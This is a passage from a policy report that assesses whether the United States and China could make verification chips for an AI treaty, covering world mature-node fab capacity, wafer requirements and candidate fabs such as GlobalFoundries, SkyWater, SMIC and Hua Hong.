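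China's figures are probably too low. Its chipmakers have little reason to publish their capacity while other governments are complaining about excess supply, and commercial databases have sometimes added Chinese investments only after the press reported them. The OECD says its own estimate is likely below China's real capacity. The undercount does not affect whether China could make enough verification chips, since even the low estimate gives it the largest capacity in the world.

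### Why TrendForce and Yole give different shares

News reports more often quote shares of "foundry capacity" from two market research firms, TrendForce in Taiwan and Yole Group in France. The two firms mean different things by the term.

The next table lists them beside shares calculated from the OECD data. Multiplying the 244 mature-logic fabs in that data by their average size of 47,000 WSPM gives a world total of about 11.5 million WSPM, so the percentages in the first row are approximate.

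| Source and date | What it counts | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD data, 2025 | Fabs able to make mature logic | 37% | 22% | Not stated | 11% | 7% |
| TrendForce, 2023 | Foundries, all nodes | 26% | 46% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Yole, 2024 | Foundries and integrated manufacturers, all nodes | 21% | 23% | 19% | 13% | 10% |

The second row comes from TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023). The third comes from Yole Group's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030*, except for the Japanese figure, which comes from SemiMedia's *Mainland China set to lead global wafer foundry capacity by 2030* (2025).

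Japan has 2% of the world's capacity in TrendForce's count and 13% in Yole Group's, mainly because the two firms define "foundry" differently. TrendForce appears to use the word in its ordinary sense, and Japan has few such companies. The company list in Yole's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* also includes integrated manufacturers such as Sony, Toshiba and Texas Instruments, which it labels "captive" foundries, and memory makers such as Kioxia and Micron. The inclusion of memory makers also explains why South Korea's share is higher in Yole's count. Taiwan's share is lower there because its large foundries are a smaller part of a much larger total.

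TrendForce's figure better indicates where a government could place an ordinary commercial order. Yole's wider count is closer to the capacity a state could use if it were willing to compel an integrated manufacturer to make chips for it. Neither figure is limited to mature nodes.

TrendForce publishes separate forecasts for mature nodes and has raised them. In 2023, TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) reported a TrendForce forecast that China's share of mature foundry capacity would rise from 29% that year to 33% in 2027. By December, the forecast for 2027 was 39%. TrendForce's *China’s Nexchip Reportedly to Overtake Taiwan’s VIS and PSMC in 2025* (2025) forecasts a share of 49% by 2030, up from 22% in 2021, and adds that it might pass 50%. China's share is smaller at 28nm, the newest of the mature nodes, where Liang's *China's 28nm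 foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* puts it at less than a third.

Yole Group's estimate of China's share of total capacity has also risen, from 21% in 2024 to more than 26% in 2025. If total capacity grew by about 4%, the annual rate Yole expects from 2025, Chinese capacity would have had to grow by nearly 30% in one year. Some of the increase more likely comes from revised data. A change of a few points between two editions of such a report is weak evidence of a real change in capacity.

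Yole Group's figures are most useful on ownership because they break down capacity by both location and the owner's headquarters. In 2024, 21% of world capacity was in China, but Chinese companies owned only about 15% of world capacity, so foreign companies owned more than a quarter of the capacity in China. American companies owned about 20% of world capacity, half of it abroad. Southeast Asia had 6% of world capacity within its borders but no domestic producers, according to Yole. These figures are rounded and, read literally, would mean that the United States has no foreign-owned fabs, although Samsung has one there.

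Another estimate covers only 200 mm fabs, which account for much of the production at older nodes. SEMI expects these fabs to have a capacity of 7.7 million wafers a month in 2026, with Chinese companies holding 1.7 million, or 22%. The forecast appears in *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site 快科技 of a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

A state's share of world capacity shows how much other countries' industries depend on it, but it's a poor measure of whether the state could supply itself, because a small percentage of a very large industry can be more than enough.

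### How many wafers ten million chips would take

Nobody knows how many verification chips a treaty would require, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose a state wants ten million chips of 25 mm², 5 mm on each side, and makes them on 200 mm wafers. A standard approximation for the number of chips, or dies, that fit on a wafer is:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and *S* is the chip's area in square millimetres. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the chip's area. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For this chip the result is 1,257 − 89, or about 1,168.

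Some dies will have defects. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the fraction of dies without any is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is exp(−0.25 × 0.2), or 95%. Each wafer then provides about 1,110 good dies, so ten million chips require about 9,000 wafers.

A treaty party would want spares, and inspectors would destroy some chips to look inside them. Doubling the order to 18,000 wafers should cover both, since Aarne and Petrie suggest exhaustive tests on only about one device in a thousand. Spread over a year, that is 1,500 wafers a month.

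The next table repeats the calculation for a 100 mm² chip. This might be closer to the size of an FPGA, which needs much more silicon than a custom chip to hold the same logic.

| Step | 25 mm² chip | 100 mm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 1,168 | 270 |
| Yield | 95% | 82% |
| Good dies per wafer | 1,110 | 221 |
| Wafers for ten million chips | 9,000 | 45,300 |
| Wafers per month for a year, after doubling | 1,500 | 7,500 |
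| Share of an average mature-logic fab | 3% | 16% |

The larger chip has four times the area but needs five times as many wafers, because more of each wafer is lost at the edge and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The last row uses the OECD's average of 47,000 WSPM. Since that figure is in 200 mm equivalents, the shares would be about the same in a 28 nm fab that used 300 mm wafers.

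A fab with many more defects could still make enough chips. At one defect per square centimetre, five times the assumed density, the small chip would need about 1,830 wafers a month and the large one about 16,800, or 36% of an average fab's capacity. The calculation ignores the narrow gaps that a saw needs between chips and any chips that fail during packaging, but including them would not change this conclusion.

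### Is ten million the right number?

The amount of chipmaking capacity a treaty would use depends heavily on the design of the verification system. Each network tap serves a whole group of servers, so there would be far fewer taps than AI processors. The auditing rooms would need even fewer devices. Ten thousand small comparison chips would fit on about nine wafers, not counting spares, and designing them would take far more effort than making them.

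A design that puts a security chip beside every AI processor would need many more. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would take about three years to ship ten million, but TPUs are only one product line. By January 2026 the world's AI chips already had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The number of physical chips could be higher or lower, but the figure suggests that ten million security chips would not be enough to cover every AI processor in the world for long.

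The total is also growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The number of chips should grow more slowly, because each new model provides more computing power. The same paper reports that TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter, while the computing power they provided doubled.

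The number of wafers needed rises in proportion to the number of chips. A hundred million small chips would need about 15,000 wafers a month for a year, a third of an average fab's capacity. A hundred million large chips would need about 75,000 wafers a month, more than the capacity of one and a half average fabs. Making the large chips would be a serious industrial project for a small state, but would use only about 6% of Japan's mature-logic capacity or less than 2% of China's.

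A state with little AI hardware could need a large supply of verification chips to check a rival that has a lot. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If each side supplied the network taps for the other's data centres, China would have to make roughly seven times as many as the United States. If every AI processor in both countries carried one chip from each side, both would have to make the same number.

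### Where capacity could still run short

Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts average use of the world's fabs at 73% of capacity in 2025 and forecasts little change over the coming years. On that basis, an average mature-logic fab would have more than 12,000 wafers a month to spare, enough for either chip in the table, though a particular fab that is large enough may already be full.

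The older fabs are much busier. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) reports that the ten largest foundries were using 88% of their 200 mm capacity, and forecasts 90% for the second half of the year. At 90%, an average fab would have spare capacity for about 4,700 wafers a month. That would be enough for the small chip, but the large one would need 7,500, so the fab would have to turn other customers away or share the order with another fab.

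AI is part of the cause, because AI servers need many power chips, which fabs make largely on 200 mm wafers. Meanwhile, TSMC and Samsung have been cutting their 200 mm capacity. TrendForce estimates that average foundry prices for these wafers rose by 5% to 15% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Demand for FPGAs at 40 and 28 nm is also rising, so a government that wanted to use them for verification would compete with data-centre builders for the same production lines.

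*Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers and industry sources generally expect the current constraints on mature nodes to last longer than the shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, and that they could continue through 2028. TSMC also plans to reduce its 300 mm mature-node capacity over one to three years, according to TrendForce, so Taiwan's total is likely to fall below its September 2025 level.

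A shortage like this would make verification chips more expensive, but it would be less likely to stop a state from making them. A government can outbid other customers for 3% of a domestic fab's capacity, or order the company that runs it to put treaty work first. A government without a domestic fab could do neither if the foreign foundry's own government also wanted the capacity.

Volume could be an obstacle for a state whose only trustworthy fab is very small. The OECD database includes 145 research and pilot lines, and a government might prefer such a line because it could guard the building and vet everyone who worked there. A line that processed 1,000 wafers a month would take a year and a half to complete the order for small chips, and seven and a half years for large ones. Its owner would have good reason to keep the chip small, or to use the line only for the devices most important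 to security.

National totals also make fabs look more interchangeable than they are. Two processes at the same node can differ so much that a chip designed for one will not work on the other. In an OECD example, one company's 40 nm radio process would be of little use for making a power chip designed for another company's 40 nm process. A state with 20 suitable fabs might have only one ready to make its verification chip, and losing that fab would stop production until engineers had adapted the design to another.

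That would take time even with plenty of idle machines. According to TrendForce, a new product typically takes nearly a year to go from tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the fab, to mass production. But an average fab working on nothing else could start all 18,000 wafers for the small chip in less than two weeks. A government worried about delay would therefore gain much more by finishing the design early and preparing a second fab to make it than by adding capacity.

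## The United States: GlobalFoundries, SkyWater, Texas Instruments and government fabs

The United States could already make verification chips at home, in far larger numbers than a treaty is likely to require. Its main weaknesses are that no American-owned foundry appears to take outside designs at 28 or 40 nm, and that most FPGAs from American companies are made in Asia.

The table lists the main candidate fabs. The nodes for GlobalFoundries and Intel come from Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. Those for SkyWater's Texas fab come from Infineon (2025), the fab's previous owner.

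| Site | Company and home of its owner | Nodes | Wafer size | Takes outside designs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, New York | GlobalFoundries (Abu Dhabi) | 22 and 12 nm | 300 mm | Yes |
| Near Burlington, Vermont | GlobalFoundries (Abu Dhabi) | 90 to 180 nm | 200 mm | Yes |
| Bloomington, Minnesota | SkyWater (United States) | 90 nm and older | 200 mm | Yes |
| Austin, Texas | SkyWater (United States) | 65 to 130 nm | 200 mm | Yes, increasingly |
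| Austin, Texas | Samsung (South Korea) | 14 to 65 nm | 300 mm | Yes |
| Dallas area and Sherman, Texas | Texas Instruments (United States) | Mainly 65 nm and older | 300 mm | Not routinely |
| Lehi, Utah | Texas Instruments (United States) | 45 and 65 nm, 28 nm planned | 300 mm | Not routinely |
| East Fishkill, New York | onsemi (United States) | 65 nm, with rights to a 45 nm process | 300 mm | Not routinely |
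| Chandler, Arizona | Intel (United States) | 12 nm, planned for 2027 | 300 mm | Yes |
| Camas, Washington | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 160 nm and older | 200 mm | Yes |

### GlobalFoundries and its owner in Abu Dhabi

GlobalFoundries has its headquarters in New York State, but Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, controls it. The company was formed in 2009, when the American processor maker AMD moved its factories into a joint venture with the emirate. Mubadala held about four-fifths of the shares in early 2025, and Fitzgerald (2026) still describes the company as UAE-backed in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*.

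The US government is also becoming a shareholder in GlobalFoundries. Its stake will rise from 3% to 7% (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*), which is far too little to outvote a majority owner.

The Malta fab made 400,000 wafers a year in early 2024, according to Area Development. This is equivalent to about 75,000 wafers a month in 200 mm terms. The doubled order for ten million small verification chips would use about 2% of that output for a year. The fab's 22 nm process, 22FDX, can include the non-volatile memory that many verification devices would need.

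The Vermont fab is older and in some ways a better match. IBM built it and ran it for decades before transferring it to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Tom's Hardware lists "secure elements" among the products of the 90, 130 and 180 nm processes that GlobalFoundries runs in Vermont and Dresden. These are small chips that protect secret keys, for example in bank cards, and a verification chip would need many of the same features. GlobalFoundries also plans to use the Vermont site for its first high-volume line of gallium nitride power chips, which may leave less space and fewer engineers for logic chips.

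In October 2026 GlobalFoundries announced that Japan would provide up to $21 billion for two more fabs in Malta, as part of a trade agreement with the United States. Construction of the first began in November, with $570 million in incentives from New York State, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries breaks ground on first Japan-funded fab in New York* (2026). The company's announcement, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*, says the first fab should come online in 2029 and eventually add about 900,000 wafers a year. In 200 mm terms that is nearly 170,000 a month, about a fifth of the OECD's figure for all American mature-logic capacity.

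The second fab would be about the same size, but the partners have until the end of 2028 to decide whether to build it. Breen, the GlobalFoundries chief executive, says the decision will depend on the market.

Not all of this will be mature-node capacity. HardverFokusz.hu's *Két új chipgyárat épít a Globalfoundries Maltában* (2026) says the fabs will run FinFET and SOI processes. GlobalFoundries' FinFET process is 12 nm, and its SOI processes include 22FDX. The Hungarian site is a weak source because it gives the wrong year for the groundbreaking, but its description fits what Malta makes now. If it is correct, the new fabs will add a lot of capacity at 22 nm and below, and perhaps none at 28 or 40 nm.

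In an unusual arrangement, the US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the buildings and machines, while GlobalFoundries operates them and collects fees for at least 20 years. American officials would therefore have a stronger legal claim on these fabs than on the existing one, but they would still need GlobalFoundries' process recipes and staff.

Commercial customers will also want fab capacity. Dina reports that Renesas and Apple will be early customers of the new fabs. GlobalFoundries has agreed to supply TSMC with silicon interposers, the layers of wiring that connect chips inside an AI processor's package. Large-scale production should begin in 2028 (Combs, 2026, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*).

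### SkyWater, now a subsidiary of IonQ

SkyWater is much smaller than GlobalFoundries, but no foreign investor controls it. Its original fab, a Minnesota plant formerly owned by the chipmaker Cypress, makes chips at 90 nm and older nodes.

In 2020 Google and SkyWater released an open-source process design kit for the 130 nm process at SkyWater's Minnesota fab. A treaty party would therefore not have to wait for a kit, and its engineers could lay out a chip for the fab without signing a confidentiality agreement. Outside reviewers could check the layout against the same design rules, though this would not prove that the fab built what the files describe.

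In June 2025, SkyWater bought a second, larger fab, Fab 25 in Austin, from the German chipmaker Infineon. Fab 25 makes chips at 130 to 65 nm. SemiWiki reports that it added about 400,000 wafer starts a year (roughly 33,000 a month). Small verification chips would use 4% to 5% of that capacity.

Infineon used Fab 25 in Austin to make its own chips. When Infineon and SkyWater announced the fab's sale, Infineon said it was making up to a billion chips a year for car, industrial and communications companies. SkyWater is now turning the fab into a foundry. Its machines count towards American capacity today, but outside customers will gain access to them only gradually, because a long-term agreement commits SkyWater to keep supplying Infineon.

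IonQ, a quantum computing company based in Maryland, agreed to buy SkyWater for $1.8 billion, and SkyWater announced on 31 July 2026 that the deal had closed. Three days before, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ended its waiting period early (Meador, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*).

The FTC approved IonQ's acquisition of SkyWater without conditions because its two commissioners could not agree on any (Godoy 2026, *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry*). Chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted IonQ to guarantee fair access for rival quantum companies, some of which have contracts with SkyWater. Meador, the other commissioner, did not think the merger would reduce competition.

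IonQ's purchase of SkyWater formally changes little for a treaty, since SkyWater is still American-owned and says it will continue to serve outside customers. But IonQ bought the company partly to speed up its own quantum computers, and no FTC order prevents it from giving its own chips priority. A government that planned to rely on SkyWater would be wise to contract for a guaranteed number of wafers.

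### Why Texas Instruments' new fabs add less than they seem to

Texas Instruments (TI) is building more mature-node capacity than any other American company. In June 2025 it announced plans to spend more than $60 billion on seven fabs in Texas and Utah. The first of four planned fabs in Sherman, Texas, began production that December. The OECD lists TI second, after the memory maker Micron, among the five companies responsible for more than 90% of planned new capacity in the United States.

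Most of this is for analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as voltage, sound and temperature. The United States already has 1.90 million wafers a month of analog capacity, according to the OECD, more than twice its mature-logic capacity. Analog chips need precise resistors and transistors that withstand high voltages, while digital chips need millions of small, identical transistors and many layers of fine wiring. A fab that makes excellent analog chips may therefore lack the machines and recipes to make digital ones.

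TI's other main business is embedded processors, including microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip. These are digital, and many contain flash memory. The fab in Lehi, Utah, which TI bought from Micron in 2021, can make them at 65 and 45 nm, and TI plans to go down to 28 nm in a second fab next door. Lehi therefore probably has the technical ability to make a good verification chip.

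The obstacle is TI's business model. As an integrated manufacturer, it does not routinely give outsiders a process design kit or reserve production for their layouts. It has made chips for other companies, most notably SPARC processors for the computer maker Sun Microsystems into the 2000s. But Sun was a large, long-term customer, and TI would have little commercial reason to do the same for a few thousand wafers.

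The usual legal tool for ordering Texas Instruments (TI) to make chips for the government is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which officials can require a company to put defence orders ahead of others. But the Act's regulations allow a company to reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and TI could argue that it does not sell foundry services. Congress could change the rules, and a president might find other means of pressure, but either would take longer than placing an order with a foundry.

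A better approach might be to give TI a specification instead of a finished layout. TI's engineers would design the chip with their own tools, and the company would make it like any other TI product. The government would lose some control over the design and would need to place its own reviewers inside the company. Some of the simplest verification jobs might not need a new chip, since a stock microcontroller could compare two short results. The buyer would have to specify where TI made the microcontroller, because the company also has fabs in Japan, Germany and China.

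### Samsung, Intel and the smaller foundries

Samsung has run a fab in Austin since the 1990s. It is now a foundry for nodes from 65 to 14 nm, including 28 nm, which makes it the most obvious place in the country to order a 28 nm chip. But Samsung is a South Korean company. Its newer site in Taylor, Texas, is for much more advanced chips.

Intel is American, but nearly all its capacity is at nodes newer than 28 nm. Its most relevant project is a 12 nm process it is developing with the Taiwanese foundry UMC, for production in Chandler from 2027. The fabs there are largely paid for, so prices could be reasonable. A verification chip would work at 12 nm, but inspectors would find it harder to examine than one made at an older node, and UMC would know the process as well as Intel does.

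Onsemi, an Arizona-based maker of power chips and sensors, owns a 300 mm fab at East Fishkill, New York, another former IBM plant. GlobalFoundries agreed to sell it in 2019 in a deal that also gave onsemi access to 65 and 45 nm logic processes. Onsemi has since used the site mainly for its own products. Like TI's fab in Utah, it has suitable machines that a government could not easily book.

Smaller foundries make chips at older nodes. TSMC's plant in Camas, Washington, makes chips at about 160 nm and above, and the Israeli company Tower Semiconductor has a fab in Newport Beach, California, for radio and other analog chips. Both have foreign owners. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota specialises in power and sensor chips, so it would be a poor choice for digital logic.

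### Is there a gap between 65 and 22 nm?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department began a survey of how American industry uses Chinese mature-node chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, which drew on responses from 22 supplier organisations, quotes one supplier that knew of no "commercially-available, cost-effective U.S.-based 22nm or 40nm foundries with sufficient capacity". This is one company's opinion, and "cost-effective" could mean only that Asian foundries were cheaper.

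The remark is no longer right about whether a 22 nm foundry exists. Tom's Hardware lists 22FDX as in production at both Dresden and Malta, and AIwire (June 2025) quoted Breen describing FDX as one of several GlobalFoundries technologies "manufactured right here in the U.S." It is less clear how many 22FDX wafers Malta makes. GlobalFoundries' managers say customers want more 22FDX than the company can supply, so the supplier's complaint about capacity may well still be true. The first of the new Malta fabs could relieve the shortage, but not before 2029.

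At 40 nm the supplier appears to have been right. The next table shows where a customer could go in 2026.

| Node | Foundry service in the United States | American-owned fabs with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | SkyWater and Samsung, both in Austin | TI, onsemi |
| 40 to 45 nm | None clearly on offer | TI in Lehi, onsemi in East Fishkill |
| 28 nm | Samsung in Austin | TI in Lehi, planned |
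| 22 nm | GlobalFoundries in Malta | Intel |

GlobalFoundries sells 28, 40 and 45 nm processes, but it makes the 28 nm chips in Dresden and Singapore, and the 40 and 45 nm chips in Singapore. An American customer can therefore sign a contract with a company in New York and receive wafers from Asia. Samsung's older processes could substitute for some 40 nm designs, although engineers would have to redo the layout.

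If engineers had planned a treaty chip for 40 nm and had to move it to SkyWater's 65 nm process, the government would still get its chips, but it would pay more and wait longer. If area grows with the square of the node name, which is only a rough guide, a 25 mm² chip would become (65/40)² ≈ 2.6 times as large, or about 66 mm². With the same assumptions about defects and spares as before, ten million of these chips would need about 4,500 wafers a month for a year, which is about 14% of Fab 25's capacity.

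Speed is a more serious difficulty. A 65 nm chip is slower and uses more power than a 40 nm one, so a network tap might need several chips to keep up with a fast cable. A designer who could not accept that would probably skip 40 nm and use 22FDX at Malta. The gap at 40 nm is a nuisance for American companies that already have 40 nm products, but a government starting a new design can plan around it.

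### Trusted suppliers and government fabs

The Defense Department has faced a version of this problem for decades, because weapons need custom chips that nobody has tampered with. In 2004 it began paying IBM for guaranteed access to a secure American fab. The arrangement grew into an accreditation system run by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency. Accreditation covers design houses, mask shops, packaging plants and test companies as well as fabs, so a chip can stay with accredited suppliers from design to delivery.

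To accredit a supplier, DMEA checks who owns the company, who can enter the building, how staff handle design files, and whether the supplier can account for each wafer at every step. It does not take finished chips apart to prove that they contain nothing extra. Accreditation is still close to what the United States needs as a buyer of chips for verification, because the purpose is to stop an adversary from reaching the chip during manufacture. It would not reassure China, but Chinese inspectors would rely on their own chips.

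GlobalFoundries' fabs in Malta, New York, and in Vermont both have the accreditation, according to Semiconductor Digest. The Malta fab and SkyWater hold it at Category 1A. I-Connect007 describes the Vermont plant as the country's first and largest trusted 200 mm fab. GlobalFoundries has a $3.1 billion Defense Department contract, according to Tom's Hardware.

GlobalFoundries makes chips for American weapons although it is under Emirati control. US security rules allow this if the foreign owner accepts arrangements that keep it away from classified work. The Pentagon had little choice in 2015, when IBM left chipmaking and GlobalFoundries took over the fabs the programme depended on. Officials have already decided that they can manage this foreign owner. They might decide the same for verification chips, although GlobalFoundries would fail a strict reading of the ownership test.

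Fab ownership can also change quickly. IBM's two fabs went to GlobalFoundries, which later sold one of them to onsemi. SkyWater has gone from Cypress to private investors, then to the stock market, and now to IonQ. An arms-control treaty might last for decades, so the United States would need a contract or a law that survived the sale of the fab.

A few fabs belong to the government or work almost entirely for it. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico makes radiation-hardened chips for nuclear weapons, mostly on a 350 nm process. MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts has a 200 mm line, capable of 90 nm, that it uses mainly for research and prototypes. DMEA has a small fab in California, where it reproduces parts that industry no longer sells. The defence contractor Honeywell makes radiation-hardened chips at 150 nm in Minnesota.

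These fabs make chips in small batches, so none of them could supply a security chip for every AI processor in a large country. But a single standard batch of 25 wafers would yield nearly 28,000 small chips, and an auditing room needs only a handful. Lincoln Laboratory could therefore plausibly make every comparison device the United States needed and guard each one throughout production. Sandia's 350 nm process is less suitable because, by the same rough scaling as before, a circuit that fits in 25 mm² at 90 nm would need almost 380 mm², which is impractically large for a cheap, simple device.

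### Most American FPGAs are made in Asia

American companies dominate the FPGA business, but few of them make their chips at home.

| Company | Typical products | Who makes the chips |
|---|---|---|
| AMD (formerly Xilinx) | 28, 16 and 7 nm families | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Altera | Older 55 and 28 nm families | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Altera | Stratix 10 and Agilex, 14 nm and newer | Intel, in the United States and elsewhere |
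| Microchip | PolarFire, 28 nm, and older 65 nm families | UMC, in Taiwan |
| Lattice | Nexus, 28 nm, and newer 16 nm families | Samsung, in South Korea, and TSMC |

Altera's newer products are the main exception. Intel owned Altera from 2015 until September 2025, when it sold a majority to the American investment firm Silver Lake. Intel still makes Altera's larger FPGAs, and it has run the processes used for them at sites in the United States, Ireland and Israel, so a government buyer would need written confirmation of which fab made a particular batch.

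The FPGAs most likely to be made in the United States are also among the hardest to inspect, because they are large, dense chips at 14 nm or below and load their configuration from separate memory at every start. Microchip's PolarFire would be easier to inspect, since it uses a mature node and stores its configuration in memory on the chip itself, but it is made in Taiwan.

The United States could get around this by making a new FPGA at home. QuickLogic, a small Californian company, sells FPGA circuitry that designers can include in their own chips, and it has adapted that circuitry to SkyWater's 90 nm process. Since 2022 it has been developing a radiation-hardened FPGA for the Defense Department, with SkyWater among its partners. A 90 nm FPGA would hold much less logic than a modern one, but the small size of TrustGuard's code suggests that some verification devices would fit, though probably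 not a tap for the fastest links.

### What the CHIPS Act paid for

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for American chip factories. Companies receive their awards in instalments as they meet targets, so the announced amount is the most a company can receive. The table shows the awards that matter most here.

| Company | Maximum direct award | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Final in November 2024; in August 2025 the government took shares in exchange for the unpaid part |
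| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Final in December 2024, mainly for advanced chips at Taylor |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | Final in December 2024, for two fabs in Sherman and one in Lehi |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.5 billion | Final in November 2024, amended in October 2026 |
| SkyWater | $16 million | Proposed in late 2024, for new equipment in Minnesota |

The GlobalFoundries award was the largest for a foundry that concentrates on older processes. It was meant to help pay for a new fab at Malta and modernise the Vermont plant. Under the October amendment, $955 million of it will instead speed up work on silicon photonics, silicon-germanium radio chips and advanced packaging, mostly for data centres and communications. In July 2026 the company won a further $300 million for research, according to The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries wins $300 million US award to develop faster chips*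 (2026). Japan's investment will more than replace the money diverted from ordinary chipmaking.

The OECD's data show no planned American mature-logic capacity as of September 2025. But GlobalFoundries had by then been promising a new fab for years under its original Malta plan, and expected to raise the site's output to a million wafers a year. The OECD may have missed the project, or classed it as advanced logic because Malta makes 12 nm chips. Either way, zero is too low a figure for planned capacity that could make verification chips.

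SkyWater's proposed award was about 1% the size of GlobalFoundries'. American policy has subsidised production on American soil with much less regard for who owns the fab. That is a sensible way to protect carmakers from a shortage, but it serves verification less well because it has left the American-owned part of the foundry business small and dependent on 200 mm equipment.

### How the United States does on the four tests

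The United States passes the location test. It has working foundries at 22, 28 and 65 nm and several older nodes. It could also package chips at home; SkyWater, for instance, has a packaging operation in Florida.

The United States passes the ownership test at 65 nm and above because of SkyWater. From 45 down to 28 nm, it would have to persuade or compel Texas Instruments or onsemi to do unfamiliar work. At 22 nm, it would rely on Mubadala, GlobalFoundries' majority owner. Abu Dhabi seems very unlikely to refuse outright, since the factory, its staff and its most loyal government customer are all in the United States. A less obvious risk is that Mubadala might learn how the chips work, which could matter if the Emirates, which have large AI data centres of their own, joined the treaty or hosted computers for another member.

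The supply test is harder to judge. Some of the wafers come from foreign-owned plants in the United States, including a 300 mm plant that the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers opened in Sherman in 2025. The country has plenty of helium and its own makers of photoresist and photomasks. 22FDX needs special wafers with a buried layer of insulator, and their leading supplier is the French company Soitec. Most of the other foreign suppliers are in allied countries, so the United States is less likely than China or Russia to face a complete embargo. Chinese limits on tungsten or gallium are more likely, but a fab uses little of either per chip, and a modest stockpile would last a verification programme for a long time.

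Domestic accidents deserve as much attention as embargoes. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Austin and stopped production at two fabs there, Samsung's and the one SkyWater now owns. Both took weeks to recover, and they are the only foundries in the table that offer 65 nm. The government could reduce the risk by preparing a second version of its chip that a fab in Vermont or Minnesota could make.

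The United States fails the tool test because it has no lithography supplier, but it is closer to passing than this suggests. ASML makes important scanner parts in Connecticut and the scanners' lasers in San Diego, at companies it bought from American owners. If the government seized those sites, it would have skilled people and some of the components that are hardest to make, but not a complete machine.

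The United States could also make small volumes of chips without masks. In 2024 Multibeam, a Californian company, introduced an electron-beam machine for this, and SkyWater was its first customer. The machine might be fast enough to make the few thousand chips that American inspectors would rely on most.

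## China: SMIC, Hua Hong and the expansion of mature-node fabs

China has more mature-logic capacity than any other country, and Chinese companies own most of it. A treaty-sized order would use very little of that capacity. The weak point is equipment, because most of the machines in Chinese fabs came from abroad and Chinese industry has yet to show that it can replace the lithography machines used at 65 nm and below.

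The two foundries that stand out are SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), with fabs in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, and Hua Hong, with fabs in Shanghai and nearby Wuxi. Hua Hong renamed itself Hua Hong Grace (华虹宏力) in June 2026. The SMIC figures in the table come from the news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The Hua Hong figures come from 华虹宏力's *二零二六年第三季度業績公佈* (2026), except the share sold in China, a second-quarter figure from Hua Hong Grace's *Reports 2026 Second Quarter Results* (2026).

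| Third quarter of 2026 | SMIC | Hua Hong |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (WSPM) | 1,117,000 | 636,000 |
| Utilisation | 97.3% | 102.9% |
| Revenue | $3.19 billion | $0.99 billion |
| Revenue from 300 mm wafers | 79% | 71% |
| Revenue from customers in China | 91% | 79% |
| Share of capacity for ten million small verification chips, doubled for spares | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| The same for large chips | 0.7% | 1.2% |

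Hua Hong's utilisation can exceed 100% because the company divides its output by an estimate of its capacity, which a fab can exceed. Neither SMIC nor Hua Hong has idle machines, so a government order would displace other customers, but only a few. SMIC added about 20,000 wafers a month between the second and third quarters, more than thirteen times what the small chips would need.

The wafers would also be cheap. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned an average of about $1,008 a wafer. At that price, the 18,000 wafers for the small chips would cost about $18 million. Hua Hong's second-quarter figures imply a lower average of about $450 a wafer, mainly because it makes many simple power components. At that price, the order would cost about $8 million. Design, masks, packaging and testing would cost extra.

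### What SMIC does not publish

SMIC offers processes from 350 nm down to 14 nm, and it makes some 7 nm-class chips for Huawei. It stopped publishing revenue by node several years ago, so outsiders can't tell how much of its capacity is at 28, 40 or 65 nm. Revenue by wafer size gives a partial answer. SMIC's 200 mm lines, which go down to about 90 nm, bring in 21% of its wafer revenue. Its 300 mm lines make everything newer, along with some older products.

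A treaty party would find much of what it needs at SMIC. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists photomask manufacturing and design services among its businesses. A new customer designs a chip to SMIC's rules, and SMIC makes a small trial batch. After packaging and testing the samples, the company moves to "risk production", when it improves the yield, and then to mass production. The trial batch might be enough to supply the few thousand comparison devices in an auditing room.

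SMIC and Hua Hong both have their headquarters, fabs and staff in mainland China. SMIC's largest shareholders are state-owned, and the Shanghai city government controls Hua Hong. It therefore matters little for the ownership test that SMIC is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and Hua Hong in Hong Kong.
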